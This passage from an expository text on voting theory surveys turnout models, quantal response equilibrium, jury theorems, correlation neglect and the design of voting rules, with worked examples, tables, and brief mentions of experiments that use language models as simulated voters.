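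An experimenter could test whether errors or students' overrating of their influence explains the turnout by multiplying all payoffs and costs by ten. With $\lambda = 7$, errors would then nearly disappear, and turnout in a QRE would fall from 30 percent to about 24 percent, the prediction without errors. If students overrated their influence instead, turnout would stay near 38 percent.

John Duffy and Margit Tavits (2008) ran a more direct test by asking people about their beliefs in a laboratory turnout game. People overestimated the chance of a close election, though less so with experience. But they voted much less often than their own estimates justified, so they can't have been acting on those estimates alone.

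Field evidence also counts against theories based on the chance of being pivotal. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2020) showed voters different polls before American elections for governor. People greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result, as Meir and Ghalme's theory requires, and they revised their estimates when they saw a poll. But whether they voted did not depend on how close they thought the race was. That is a problem for Myatt's theory too, because voters who calculate their odds of being pivotal correctly should respond to news about how close the race is.

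Laboratory evidence on how closeness affects turnout is mixed. *Turnout and Power Sharing* (Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey) compares winner-take-all elections with a system in which parties share power in proportion to their votes. In theory, turnout should be higher under winner-take-all than under power sharing when the parties are about equal, and lower when one is clearly ahead. The experiment broadly supports this. However, *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues) found that people voted more often the further ahead they expected their side to be, so polls brought out the expected majority and produced more landslides. This is the opposite of the underdog effect, and a wish to be on the winning side would explain it.

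If duty explains most of the turnout in large elections, people should respond to social pressure even when their chance of being pivotal stays the same. Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested this in Michigan's 2006 primary election. They sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in earlier elections and promising an updated list afterward. Turnout was about 38 percent in those households, compared with 30 percent in households that received nothing. Models based on the chance of being pivotal don't predict this unless they add a personal reward for voting or a penalty for staying at home.

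## Whether errors cancel in large electorates

High turnout doesn't guarantee a good result if many voters know little or vote carelessly. Defenders of large elections usually argue that mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, leaving the decision to voters who know something. Political scientists sometimes call this the miracle of aggregation.

### When errors cancel

Suppose that $n$ people vote independently and that voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. The better option's expected lead is the sum of $2p_i-1$ over all voters, and the standard deviation of the lead is at most $\sqrt n$. Errors cancel reliably if the expected lead grows faster than the standard deviation.

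*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) describes two cases that meet this condition. In Condorcet's case, every voter is better than chance by the same fixed margin. In the miracle of aggregation, a fixed share of voters know the right answer and the rest, who are the majority, vote at random. The informed share can be small. In an electorate of a million, 1,000 informed voters give the majority vote an 84 percent chance of being right, and 2,000 give it a 98 percent chance.

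Romaniega Sancho then asks how likely the condition is to hold if we know nothing about the voters. He treats each $p_i$ as an independent draw from a distribution that averages one half, and proves that, with probability one, errors fail to cancel. Voters who are worse than chance offset those who are better, and the remainder grows only as fast as $\sqrt n$. But the conclusion reverses if the average is even slightly above one half, so the theorem mainly shows how much the defence depends on evidence that voters are competent on average.

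### An edge that shrinks

In a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each juror's edge over chance shrinks as the jury grows, because jurors take less care when their votes are less likely to matter. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey remark in their jury study that majority juries, unlike unanimous ones, stop making mistakes as they grow, for any positive precision $\lambda$. That would be true if each juror's edge stayed the same.

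Take the earlier majority jury, where signals are right 70 percent of the time and a wrong verdict costs each juror 0.5. Let $P$ be the chance that the other jurors split evenly. As in the jury of three, following the signal instead of opposing it then gains $0.2P$. When this gain is small, the logit formula gives the probability of following the signal as

$$s\approx\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{4}(0.2P)=\frac12+0.05\,\lambda P.$$

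A juror votes correctly with probability $0.3+0.4s$, so the juror's edge over chance is $x = 0.02\lambda P$. By the earlier approximation for a tie in a large electorate, $P$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}\,e^{-2nx^2}$, so the edge shrinks as one over $\sqrt n$. With $k=2x\sqrt n$ again, substituting gives

$$k=0.08\,\lambda\,\varphi(k),$$

where $\varphi$ is again the standard normal density. The size of the electorate has dropped out, and the probability of a correct result tends to the normal probability $\Phi(k)$. For $\lambda=10$, $k$ is 0.305 and the limit is 0.62. For $\lambda=50$, $k$ is 0.984 and the limit is 0.84. The table gives the probability of a correct decision.

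| Voters | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With $\lambda = 10$, one person deciding alone does better than a million voters. Martinelli's model of costly information has the same borderline case when the cost rises with the square of the edge.

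The calculation assumes that all voters are equally precise, that everyone votes, that signals are independent, and that voters care only about the outcome and only for themselves. Several of these assumptions matter a great deal:

- If one voter in a hundred never makes an error, the average edge can't fall below 0.2 percentage points, and a million voters are right almost always.
- If each voter with $\lambda=10$ also gives every other voter's loss a tenth of a percent of the weight of their own, the stakes grow with the electorate, and a million voters are right 99.9 percent of the time.
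- If voters act on a perceived chance of being pivotal, as in Meir and Ghalme's turnout model, and that chance never falls below one in a hundred, the edge at $\lambda=10$ again stays at 0.2 points or more.

A rule in which errors depend on relative payoffs fitted Laury and Holt's data better than the logit formula. Whether errors cancel under this rule depends on which payoffs voters compare. If they compare their total expected payoffs from the two votes, both totals include what happens when the vote makes no difference, so the ratio approaches one as the electorate grows and voters' edge over chance shrinks as before. If they compare only the losses that their own vote would cause, the ratio stays at 7 to 3 for any number of voters. Voters who follow their signals 70 percent of the time, in line with that ratio, vote correctly 58 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 such voters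 is almost always right.

Voters may also respond to how much their vote is worth when it decides the outcome. With $\lambda=10$, they would follow their signals 88 percent of the time whatever the size of the group, and a group of 101 would decide correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Voters can behave this way by voting as if the decision were theirs alone, without working out what a tie implies.

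The swing voter experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey suggest that as groups grow, people don't become careless as fast as the logit formula implies. Suppose that there are no partisans, the two jars are equally likely, and the other students behave as predicted. An uninformed student who votes instead of abstaining then lowers the group's chance of being right by about nine percentage points in a group of seven, but by only half a point in a group of 21. If a logit QRE is fitted to the abstention rate in groups of seven, only about 40 percent of uninformed students should abstain in groups of 21, less than half the observed rate. Students may easily get into the habit of abstaining when they have no information, so a better test would have everyone vote on a private signal. With $\lambda=10$, the share of people who follow their signals should then fall from 72 percent in groups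 of three to 62 percent in groups of 11 and 54 percent in groups of 101.

### Candidates who face noisy voters

Votes that are nearly random can still influence candidates. *A theory of voting in large elections* (McKelvey and Patty, 2006) models candidates who choose platforms to maximise their expected margin of victory, and voters whose behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). With enough voters, there is an equilibrium in which all candidates adopt the policy that maximises the voters' total utility. The result also holds when people can abstain, and with two candidates the equilibrium is unique.

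As the electorate grows, each voter's chance of being pivotal falls to zero, and each voter becomes about equally likely to support any candidate. But the chance of being pivotal also becomes nearly the same for everybody. With two candidates and no abstention, each voter's probability of supporting a candidate therefore differs from one half by an amount proportional to how much that voter gains or loses from the candidate's platform. The sum of these differences is proportional to the total gain or loss in utility.

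Suppose that a policy gives 60 percent of voters a gain of 1 each and the other 40 percent a loss of 3 each. If voters made no errors, a candidate who proposed it would win by 60 to 40. In a large electorate where voters do make errors, the losses of 120 per 100 voters outweigh the gains of 60, and the candidate who opposes the policy leads on average. With $\lambda=1$, however, that candidate would win only about 59 percent of the time. The candidates' incentives come from their expected margin, which even a slightly worse platform lowers.

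The result depends on the assumption that everyone is equally noisy. In the 1999 version of the paper, McKelvey and Patty point out that this assumption implicitly fixes the weight of each person's utility. If the 40 percent who lose from the policy were three times as noisy as the rest, their losses would count as 1 each instead of 3, and both candidates would support the policy. Groups that vote more carefully would therefore have more influence than their numbers and stakes imply. The noise must also not favour either candidate on average, because a fixed personal advantage would easily outweigh the small effect of policy on each vote.

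### Noise that carries information

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) shows that errors can make a group more accurate. In its example, a stock rises one time in four. Each adviser sees either a strong signal, which proves that the stock will fall, or a weak one, which leaves a 40 percent chance that it will rise. Perfectly rational advisers recommend selling in both cases, so the advice of a hundred is right 75 percent of the time, the same as the advice of one.

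Advisers with $\lambda = 2.5$ recommend buying 27 percent of the time after a weak signal and less than 1 percent of the time after a strong one. Each gives worse advice than a rational adviser, but they recommend buying about twice as often when the stock will rise (27 percent of the time) as when it will fall (14 percent). An investor who knew these rates and consulted a hundred such advisers would be right about 96 percent of the time.

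A simple majority of these advisers would still almost always say "sell", so the investor needs to know how the advisers behave. Huang and colleagues therefore ask which rule is best for someone who doesn't know how informative the signals are. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than the best rule for someone who does know, and they look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. They prove that this is majority voting if $\lambda$ is below a threshold that depends on group size. For very precise experts, a more complicated rule can do better. They also construct cases, for every group size of three or more, in which a majority of noisy experts beats the best possible use of perfectly rational ones.

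This is consistent with the shrinking edge, because these experts try to give the right answer themselves, whether or not it changes the group's decision. Adding experts therefore doesn't make any of them less careful. The same is true of students taking a test. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, found that students' collective answers to multiple-choice tests were consistently and substantially better than the average student's.

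Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, using its temperature setting to control how random its answers were. On a task with boxes and coloured balls, the fitted $\lambda$ fell from near infinity at temperature 0 to 13 at 0.5 and 9 at 1. They used the same settings on 500 mathematics questions. Single answers were best at temperature 0, but groups of three or five answers were better at higher temperatures, partly because repeated answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical and combining them adds little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes independent experts.

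### Errors that voters share

If all voters receive the same signal and follow it, a majority of a million is no more reliable than one voter, as *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* illustrates. Real electorates lie between this case and full independence. Suppose the public evidence is misleading one time in ten, and each voter is right 40 percent of the time when it is misleading and 60 percent of the time otherwise, with errors independent given the evidence. Each voter is then right 58 percent of the time overall, which would make a large electorate of fully independent voters almost infallible. But because these voters share the same evidence, a majority of 101 is right only 88 percent of the time, and no majority, however large, can be right more than 90 percent of the time.

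The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a jury theorem that fits this kind of case. The theorem assumes only that voters are better than chance by any given amount at least as often as they are worse than chance by the same amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are more reliable but not infallible.

A shared bias does the most damage when the voters' edge is small. In the electorate of a million with $\lambda=50$, each voter's edge is 0.05 percentage points. If careless voters favoured the first name on the ballot by 0.2 points, the first candidate would almost always win, even if the other candidate were better. The same bias would do no harm if each voter's edge were one percentage point.

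Bryan Caplan argued in 2007 that voters' mistakes are systematic and that elections therefore fail to combine what people know. However, some mistakes that nearly everyone makes can improve the result.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people neglected correlation between their sources of information. Someone who reads the same report in two newspapers may treat it as two independent pieces of evidence and become too confident. *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015) shows that an electorate of such people can make better choices than a rational one.

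In their model, voters choose between a left and a right policy. They would all agree on which is better if they knew the facts, but they differ in how much evidence they need to vote against their political leaning. Suppose each voter reads one report in two places. Each report is right 70 percent of the time, and the reports are independent across voters. A rational voter counts the report once, while a voter who neglects correlation counts it twice.

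| Leaning | Share of voters | Rational voter | Voter who neglects correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly left | 10% | Always votes left | Always votes left |
| Fairly left | 15% | Always votes left | Follows the report |
| Moderate | 30% | Follows the report | Follows the report |
| Fairly right | 25% | Always votes right | Follows the report |
| Strongly right | 20% | Always votes right | Always votes right |

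If the left policy is better, it loses with 46 percent of the vote in the rational electorate but wins with 59 percent in the electorate that neglects correlation. If the right policy is better, it wins in both, with 66 and 69 percent. Overconfidence makes people with fairly strong leanings vote on their evidence, although each of them would individually do better by counting the report once.

Neglect raises the better policy's vote in both states if the "fairly left" make up between 30 and 70 percent of the two "fairly" groups. With a more lopsided electorate, neglect helps only when the electorate leans against the better policy. But that is usually when help is needed, because the policy that the electorate leans toward would win anyway. Levy and Razin assume that people vote sincerely, but in an online appendix they obtain similar results with a finite number of strategic voters.

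The benefit depends on voters having read different reports. If everyone had read the same misleading one, neglect would move more people to the wrong side. Discussion before a vote could have a similar effect. Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein (2009) modelled groups whose members share their information and ignore how much of it overlaps. Such a group can do worse than one person deciding alone, because everyone becomes overconfident in the same direction.

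### Naive voters among rational ones

Another kind of mistake can spread from voters who make it to voters who don't. *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections* (Martinelli 2011) studies an election in which people may abstain and may pay for a signal about which option is better. Each voter has a slight bias towards one option. Rational voters consider what a tie would imply about which option is better, but naive voters, who are fully cursed, do not.

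If everyone is rational and biases are small, the election produces the right decision even if getting information takes everyone some effort. Uninformed voters abstain, and the small fraction who can get information easily decide the result. When signals are right 70 percent of the time, this works if no voter's bias is more than about a fifth as strong as their desire for the right decision.

If some voters are naive and nobody gets information free, the election can fail completely. Uninformed naive voters vote for the option they favour instead of abstaining. As the electorate grows, the share of people who acquire information falls to zero, so nearly all the votes come from uninformed people. A close race is then weak evidence of which option is better, so uninformed rational voters no longer have a reason to abstain. They vote for their favourite too, and the more popular option wins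 whether or not it is better. The Mexico City experiment, which partly motivated the model, suggests that naive voters may be common.

Free information can still lead the electorate to the right choice when some voters are naive. If there are few naive voters, rational voters can offset their bias by voting the other way or abstaining. If there are many, the informed naive voters may be enough to produce the right result by themselves, because they follow their signals. Martinelli concludes that adding naive voters does harm when they are rare but may help when they are common.

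The harm in the middle range is doubtful, however. Suppose that 60 percent of people favour option A, half the electorate gets a free signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and 60 percent of voters are naive. If biases are worth between 12 and 40 percent as much as the right decision, rational voters in Martinelli's analysis vote for their favourite, and A wins even when B is better. But A would win by 26 points when better and by only 2 points when worse. A tie would be much more likely if B were better, so rational voters who favour A should switch to B, as uninformed students did to offset the partisans in the swing voter experiments. If enough of them switched, the better option would win in either case.

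## Choosing a voting rule for imperfect voters

The designer of a voting rule can't stop voters from making mistakes, but can choose a rule under which the mistakes do less harm. Eyster and Rabin argue that this choice matters more when voters are cursed, meaning that they neglect how other voters' evidence affects their votes. Voters who reason correctly partly make up for a bad rule by adjusting to it, but cursed voters don't.

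### Rules that work with sincere votes

The clearest result concerns very large electorates. Suppose that signals are right with probability $p$, that conviction takes some fixed share of the votes, and that voters want to convict if the probability of guilt is at least $q$. On an innocent signal alone, that probability is $1-p$. Even if the other votes proved the defendant guilty, a voter with cursedness $\chi$ would average that certainty with $1-p$ and arrive at only

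$$(1-\chi)+\chi(1-p)=1-\chi p.$$

If this is below $q$, which happens when $\chi$ is above $(1-q)/p$, voters with innocent signals always vote to acquit. With $p = 0.7$ and both errors equally bad ($q = 1/2$), the threshold for $\chi$ is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Below the threshold, a large electorate almost surely reaches the right verdict under any required share from just over one half to just under unanimity. If conviction takes 75 percent of the votes, for example, 48 percent of voters with innocent signals vote to convict in equilibrium. As a result, 84 percent of the electorate votes to convict a guilty defendant and 64 percent votes to convict an innocent one, so only the guilty defendant is convicted. Above the threshold, everyone votes sincerely, only 70 percent vote to convict a guilty defendant, and the electorate never convicts. That 70 percent would be enough under a two-thirds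 rule, so the electorate would still decide correctly.

The same pattern holds in smaller groups. Suppose 21 jurors see misleading evidence, so that a signal points to guilt 90 percent of the time if the defendant is guilty and 60 percent of the time if innocent. This table gives the percentage of correct verdicts under two rules.

| Votes needed to convict | Exact equilibrium | Fully cursed jurors |
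|---|---|---|
| 11 of 21 | 83 | 59 |
| 17 of 21 | 96 | 96 |

Under simple majority, cursed jurors convict most innocent defendants, while rational jurors convict fewer of them by sometimes voting to acquit on a guilty signal. Under a 17-vote rule, sincere voting is also the exact equilibrium, so the designer can choose the rule without knowing how cursed the jurors are. This still requires knowing how misleading the evidence is, which may be just as hard to learn.

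A good voting rule also can't make up for information that the votes don't reflect. If voters want to be 90 percent sure before they convict, those with $\chi$ above one third vote to acquit even after a guilty signal. Every defendant then goes free, whatever share of votes is required to convict.

The best rule for rational jurors may be a poor one for cursed jurors. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) studies jurors who are more eager to convict than the lawmaker. In its example, nine jurors have signals that are right two thirds of the time. The lawmaker wants a conviction if at least five signals point to guilt, but the jurors want one if at least three do. If five votes are enough to convict and the other jurors vote according to their signals, a juror with an innocent signal is pivotal when four others have guilty signals, and therefore wants to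 convict too.

The best rule prevents this by acquitting the defendant when too many jurors vote to convict. A false vote to convict might then free someone who is almost certainly guilty. An old Talmudic rule likewise acquitted defendants in capital cases if the judges voted unanimously to convict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the lawmaker wants to convict when guilt is more likely than not, and the jurors are willing to convict at odds of guilt as low as one to ten. The best rule then convicts on five to eight votes, convicts 79 percent of the time on four, and acquits on nine. Its verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if three votes are enough to convict.

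This rule works only if jurors weigh two unlikely cases against each other. An innocent signal leaves a one-in-three chance of guilt, and fully cursed jurors with the same preferences would want to convict even then, so the lawmaker would learn nothing from their votes.

### Rules that are easier to vote under

With three or more options, voters need to predict one another even if they already know what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if every option can win, only a dictatorship gives every voter a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. Under plurality, for example, a supporter of a weak candidate has to guess whether the candidate's other supporters will switch, which depends on what they expect, and so on.

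Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, look for rules under which this reasoning stops after one step. A rule is strategically simple if voters can find a best strategy using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and the assumption that nobody chooses a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Voters don't need to think about what others believe.

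In one such rule, a single voter picks two of the options and the others choose between them by majority. In the earlier poll, 45 of 100 voters support A, 40 support B and 15 support C, but C would win a two-way race against either rival, and B would narrowly beat A. The 99 voters who choose between two options can vote for the one they prefer, and the person who picks the pair only has to predict the two-way races. A supporter of B would pick A and B, and B would win. A supporter of A would pick a pair that includes C, because A would lose to either rival and C is that voter's second choice. A supporter of C would do the same. If the group chose the person who picks the pair at random, C would win 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

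The drawback of strategically simple rules is unequal power. Börgers and Li prove that if voters may have any preferences and any beliefs about one another's preferences, a rule is strategically simple exactly when it has a "local dictator". This means that once everyone has discarded their plainly bad strategies, one person can determine the outcome, though who that is may depend on everyone's preferences. With two voters and three options, some strategically simple rule treats both voters equally, unlike any dictatorship. But no strategically simple rule always picks the option with the highest total utility.

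Choosing between two options is simpler, but it can still take some thought. Under majority rule, people who prefer A should vote for A whatever the others do. They must compare the two votes case by case to see this, because A may lose even if they vote for it and may win even if they don't. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* describes obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as those that don't require such contingent reasoning. Majority voting is not obviously strategy-proof under Shengwu Li's 2017 definition, which requires the worst result of following the right strategy to be at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

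Unanimity is simple to follow if jurors vote one at a time and the first vote to acquit ends the matter. Jurors who want an acquittal get it at once by voting for it. Jurors who want a conviction do at least as well by voting to convict, because voting to acquit would guarantee an acquittal. But a single mistaken vote to acquit then frees the defendant, and unanimity is already the rule most sensitive to errors. The easiest rule to follow may therefore be a bad choice for voters who sometimes vote carelessly. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* finds that designers can sometimes do better with a mechanism that isn't simple, even though they can no longer predict how people will behave.

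Strategic simplicity and obvious strategy-proofness apply to voters who know which option they prefer. They don't help when evidence is spread among jurors, because each juror's preferred verdict then depends on what the others know.

### Taking a poll first

*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for voters to share scattered evidence. Everyone votes in a poll, sees the totals, and then votes again. Only the second vote counts, by majority rule. Some voters always want to accept a proposal and some always want to reject it. The rest want to accept it in one state of the world and reject it in the other.

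In the natural strategy, voters whose preference depends on the facts follow their signals in the poll, then work out which state is more likely and vote accordingly. As the electorate grows, the option that most people would choose if they knew the facts wins almost surely, and no group of voters can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their strategies together. Han and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of this kind leads to the right decision. By contrast, when people with the same goal vote only once and most signals point the same way in both states, no such equilibrium exists in which everyone uses the same non-random strategy.

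The running example is a vote on a strict pandemic policy. Of 20 voters, 5 always accept it, 6 always reject it, and 9 want it only if the disease is high-risk. The probability of high risk is 60 percent. Signals indicate "high risk" 80 percent of the time if the disease is high-risk and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct group decisions and how it changes if the electorate is ten times as large.

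| | 20 voters | 200 voters |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, in which the undecided follow their signals | 76 | 69 |
| A poll, then a vote | 76 | 98 |

The poll doesn't help the group of 20, because the undecided should accept the policy if it gets at least 11 votes in the poll, the same number it needs to win without one. With 200 voters, the policy needs 101 votes to win, but the undecided should accept it only if it gets at least 114 in the poll. Without a poll, the larger electorate usually accepts the policy even when the disease is low-risk.

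Voters don't need to calculate the cutoff exactly. In the electorate of 200, the policy averages 122 votes in the poll if the disease is high-risk and 104 if it isn't. Han and colleagues prove that any cutoffs clearly between these two averages work in a large electorate. For instance, voters could accept the policy if it did better in the poll than they expected.

Careless votes in the poll do more harm. If one undecided voter in ten votes against their signal, the group of 200 is right 86 percent of the time when nobody allows for these errors and 95 percent when everyone does. Voters also need to know roughly how many people always accept or always reject the policy, or they will misread the poll.

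Han and colleagues tested the procedure only on language models. They ran 50 elections with 40 simulated voters and signals that pointed the same way in both states. Voters running on DeepSeek R1 decided correctly 56 percent of the time in a single vote and 88 percent with a poll. Voters running on GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did no better with a poll (48 percent) than without one (50 percent).

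The earlier human experiments are encouraging. Most students at Caltech revealed their signals in a straw poll, and Esponda and Vespa's subjects drew the right conclusion much more often from votes they could see than from votes they had to imagine. A straw poll lets voters see votes they would otherwise have to imagine.

### Rules that tolerate faulty players

Kfir Eliaz asked in 2002 how to design a mechanism when some participants may behave unpredictably and nobody knows who they are. In a $k$-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's strategy remains best no matter what up to $k$ other players do. With $k = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and with $k = n-1$, where $n$ is the number of players, each player's strategy is best no matter what everyone else does.

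Eliaz found two conditions under which a designer can guarantee the intended decision in every such equilibrium. First, the designer must want to choose any option that all but at most one person rank first. Second, whenever a change in the facts changes the intended decision, there must be some alternative that at least $k+1$ people liked no better than the old decision before the change, and that at least one of them prefers to the old decision afterwards. Eliaz's mechanism is also complicated, because players must send other messages besides reporting what they know.

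Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, shows that a simple majority can be enough. The designer asks each person to report the facts and carries out the decision intended for the report that more than half of them give. If no report has a majority, a fixed default applies. With at least five people, this always produces the intended decision if fewer than $n/2-1$ of them are faulty, so a committee of seven can tolerate two faulty members and a committee of eleven can tolerate four.

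The guarantee requires everyone to know the facts and to prefer telling the truth when a lie wouldn't help them. Without that slight preference for honesty, seven people telling the same lie would be in equilibrium, because none of them could change the result alone, even though each would rather tell the truth if they had the preference. Even if a lie does change the result, it may stop mattering when one faulty player switches, and the liar would then have preferred to be honest.

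Honesty is stable for the same reason. If two members of a committee of seven are faulty and the other five tell the truth, none of the five can change the result by lying, because the other four are still a majority.

Ortner also finds that mistakes can help a group reach the honest equilibrium. Suppose people play repeatedly, usually choose their best response to the last round, and occasionally make a mistake. One mistake is enough to start the group moving from any other pattern toward honesty, but it takes at least two to move the group away from it. In the long run, if mistakes are rare, people tell the truth nearly all the time.

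This design suits a committee whose members all know whether a contractor finished the job and must report it to an outsider, but not a jury, whose members hold different evidence and may honestly disagree. The earlier result on noisy experts is more relevant to jurors who try to give the right answer whether or not their vote changes the verdict, since it gives conditions under which majority voting is the safest rule.

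### When voters must pay to learn what they want

Both kinds of design assume that people know their own preferences, or at least the facts that determine them. Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, consider people who must spend effort to find out what an option is worth to them, and who can also spend effort finding out what it is worth to others. They list three properties that a mechanism for such people should have:

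- The mechanism leaves people to work out their own preferences.
- Nobody gains by investigating someone else's preferences.
- Nobody gains by acting in a way that would convince others that their true preferences are impossible.

They prove that if everyone's choices can affect the outcome, no mechanism has all three properties for every possible kind of participant. A dictatorship and a random draw both have all three, but they don't meet that condition.

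The proof uses two bidders. The second needs a lot of effort to work out what the item is worth, which is wasted if the first values it highly and will win anyway. So in a sealed auction, the second bidder does better by investigating the first bidder's value before their own. If the designer instead reveals something about the first bidder's value during the auction, the first bidder gains by pretending to have a high value so that the second gives up.

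The theorem doesn't directly apply to voting because it assumes that participants can pay money, which ordinary voters don't do. But majority voting has part of the same problem. Suppose that three people vote on two options, and only the first two know which they prefer. The third would gain 1 from the right result, but finding out which result that is takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. The other two voters split half the time, and when they do, knowing raises the third voter's chance of getting the right result from one half to one. The expected gain from finding out is therefore 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so it isn't worth the effort.

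If the third voter can learn how the others will vote at a cost of 0.05, doing so is worthwhile. The others split half the time, and the voter then gains 0.5 at a cost of 0.3, so the information has an expected value of 0.1. Majority voting therefore has the first and third properties but lacks the second.

Letting the third voter go last and see the other votes solves the problem in this example. The other two voters have no reason to bluff, because a false vote only helps the option they dislike. With three or more options, early voters can gain by voting insincerely, so the conflict that Larson and Sandholm found for auctions could reappear.

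### A rule whose best strategy is hard to find

A rule can also work well when voters don't find the best strategy, if strategies close to the best one serve them nearly as well. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a rule for committees that make several yes-or-no decisions. Each member has one vote on every proposal, plus a stock of bonus votes to use on any of them. Members can cast more votes when they care more, which an ordinary majority vote doesn't allow.

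The right strategy is usually hard to calculate. A member has to compare the effect of an extra vote now with its effect later, which depends on how everyone else spends their votes. One intuitive feature, however, is that a member never gains by using fewer votes on a proposal because they care about it more.

Students at Caltech and UCLA played in groups of two, three or six, with two or three proposals and as many bonus votes as proposals. Their stake in each proposal was a random number from 1 to 100, for or against. With two proposals, a strategy consists of two cutoffs, the stakes in the first proposal at which a member goes from one vote to two and from two to three. The table compares the equilibrium cutoffs with the students' median cutoffs in different sessions. For groups of three, which have several equilibria, it shows the equilibrium closest to the students' behaviour.

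| Group size | Equilibrium cutoffs | Observed cutoffs | Predicted gain, storable votes | Predicted gain, ordinary majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 and 50 | 36–38 and 58–68 | 37 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 and 67 | 36–38 and 70–73 | 83 | 86 |
| 6 | 45 and 55 | 30–32 and 65–66 | 87 | 81 |

The last two columns use a scale on which 0 means that a coin toss settles every disagreement and 100 means that the side with more at stake always wins.

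Two-person groups have an especially simple equilibrium. Whatever the other person does, members do best to spend both bonus votes at once if their stake is above 50 and save both if it is below. Yet most students split their bonus votes when they had middling stakes. Students behaved much the same in groups of all sizes, as if following a rule of thumb.

Despite this, the groups earned almost exactly what equilibrium predicts, and captured on average 93 percent of the available gain over ordinary majority voting. Nearly all the students followed the intuitive part of the strategy, using more votes when they cared more. Choosing the number of votes at random would have earned them less in every treatment. With two voters, more than half of the students had cutoffs that would lose them less than 7.5 points on the table's scale if the other voter played the equilibrium strategy.

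Some of the mistakes helped. If both members of a pair cast two votes instead of one at a stake of 33, and three instead of two at 66, they would capture 44 points instead of 37. Each could gain by departing from this plan, so it isn't an equilibrium, but the students came close to following it.

Casella and colleagues found that quantal response equilibrium fitted the votes better than noisy Nash in every session. But in one version of the model, players choose only among cutoffs that make them use more votes when they care more. In the UCLA groups of two and three, this version's estimate of $\lambda$ was essentially zero. This means that students chose among these cutoffs at random, so the students' success doesn't show that they were weighing the payoffs carefully.

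Mistakes do less harm under storable votes than in unanimous juries, because a member who uses a bonus vote slightly too early usually loses little. But the experiment ruled out one kind of mistake, since the software didn't let students vote against the side they preferred.

A forgiving rule does not suit every committee. Compared with ordinary majority voting, storable votes gained 38 points on average in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, but lost 3 points in groups of three. The theory also predicts this loss, because in a group of three, one member who has saved votes can overrule the other two on the last proposal, even if that member cares less about it than they do.
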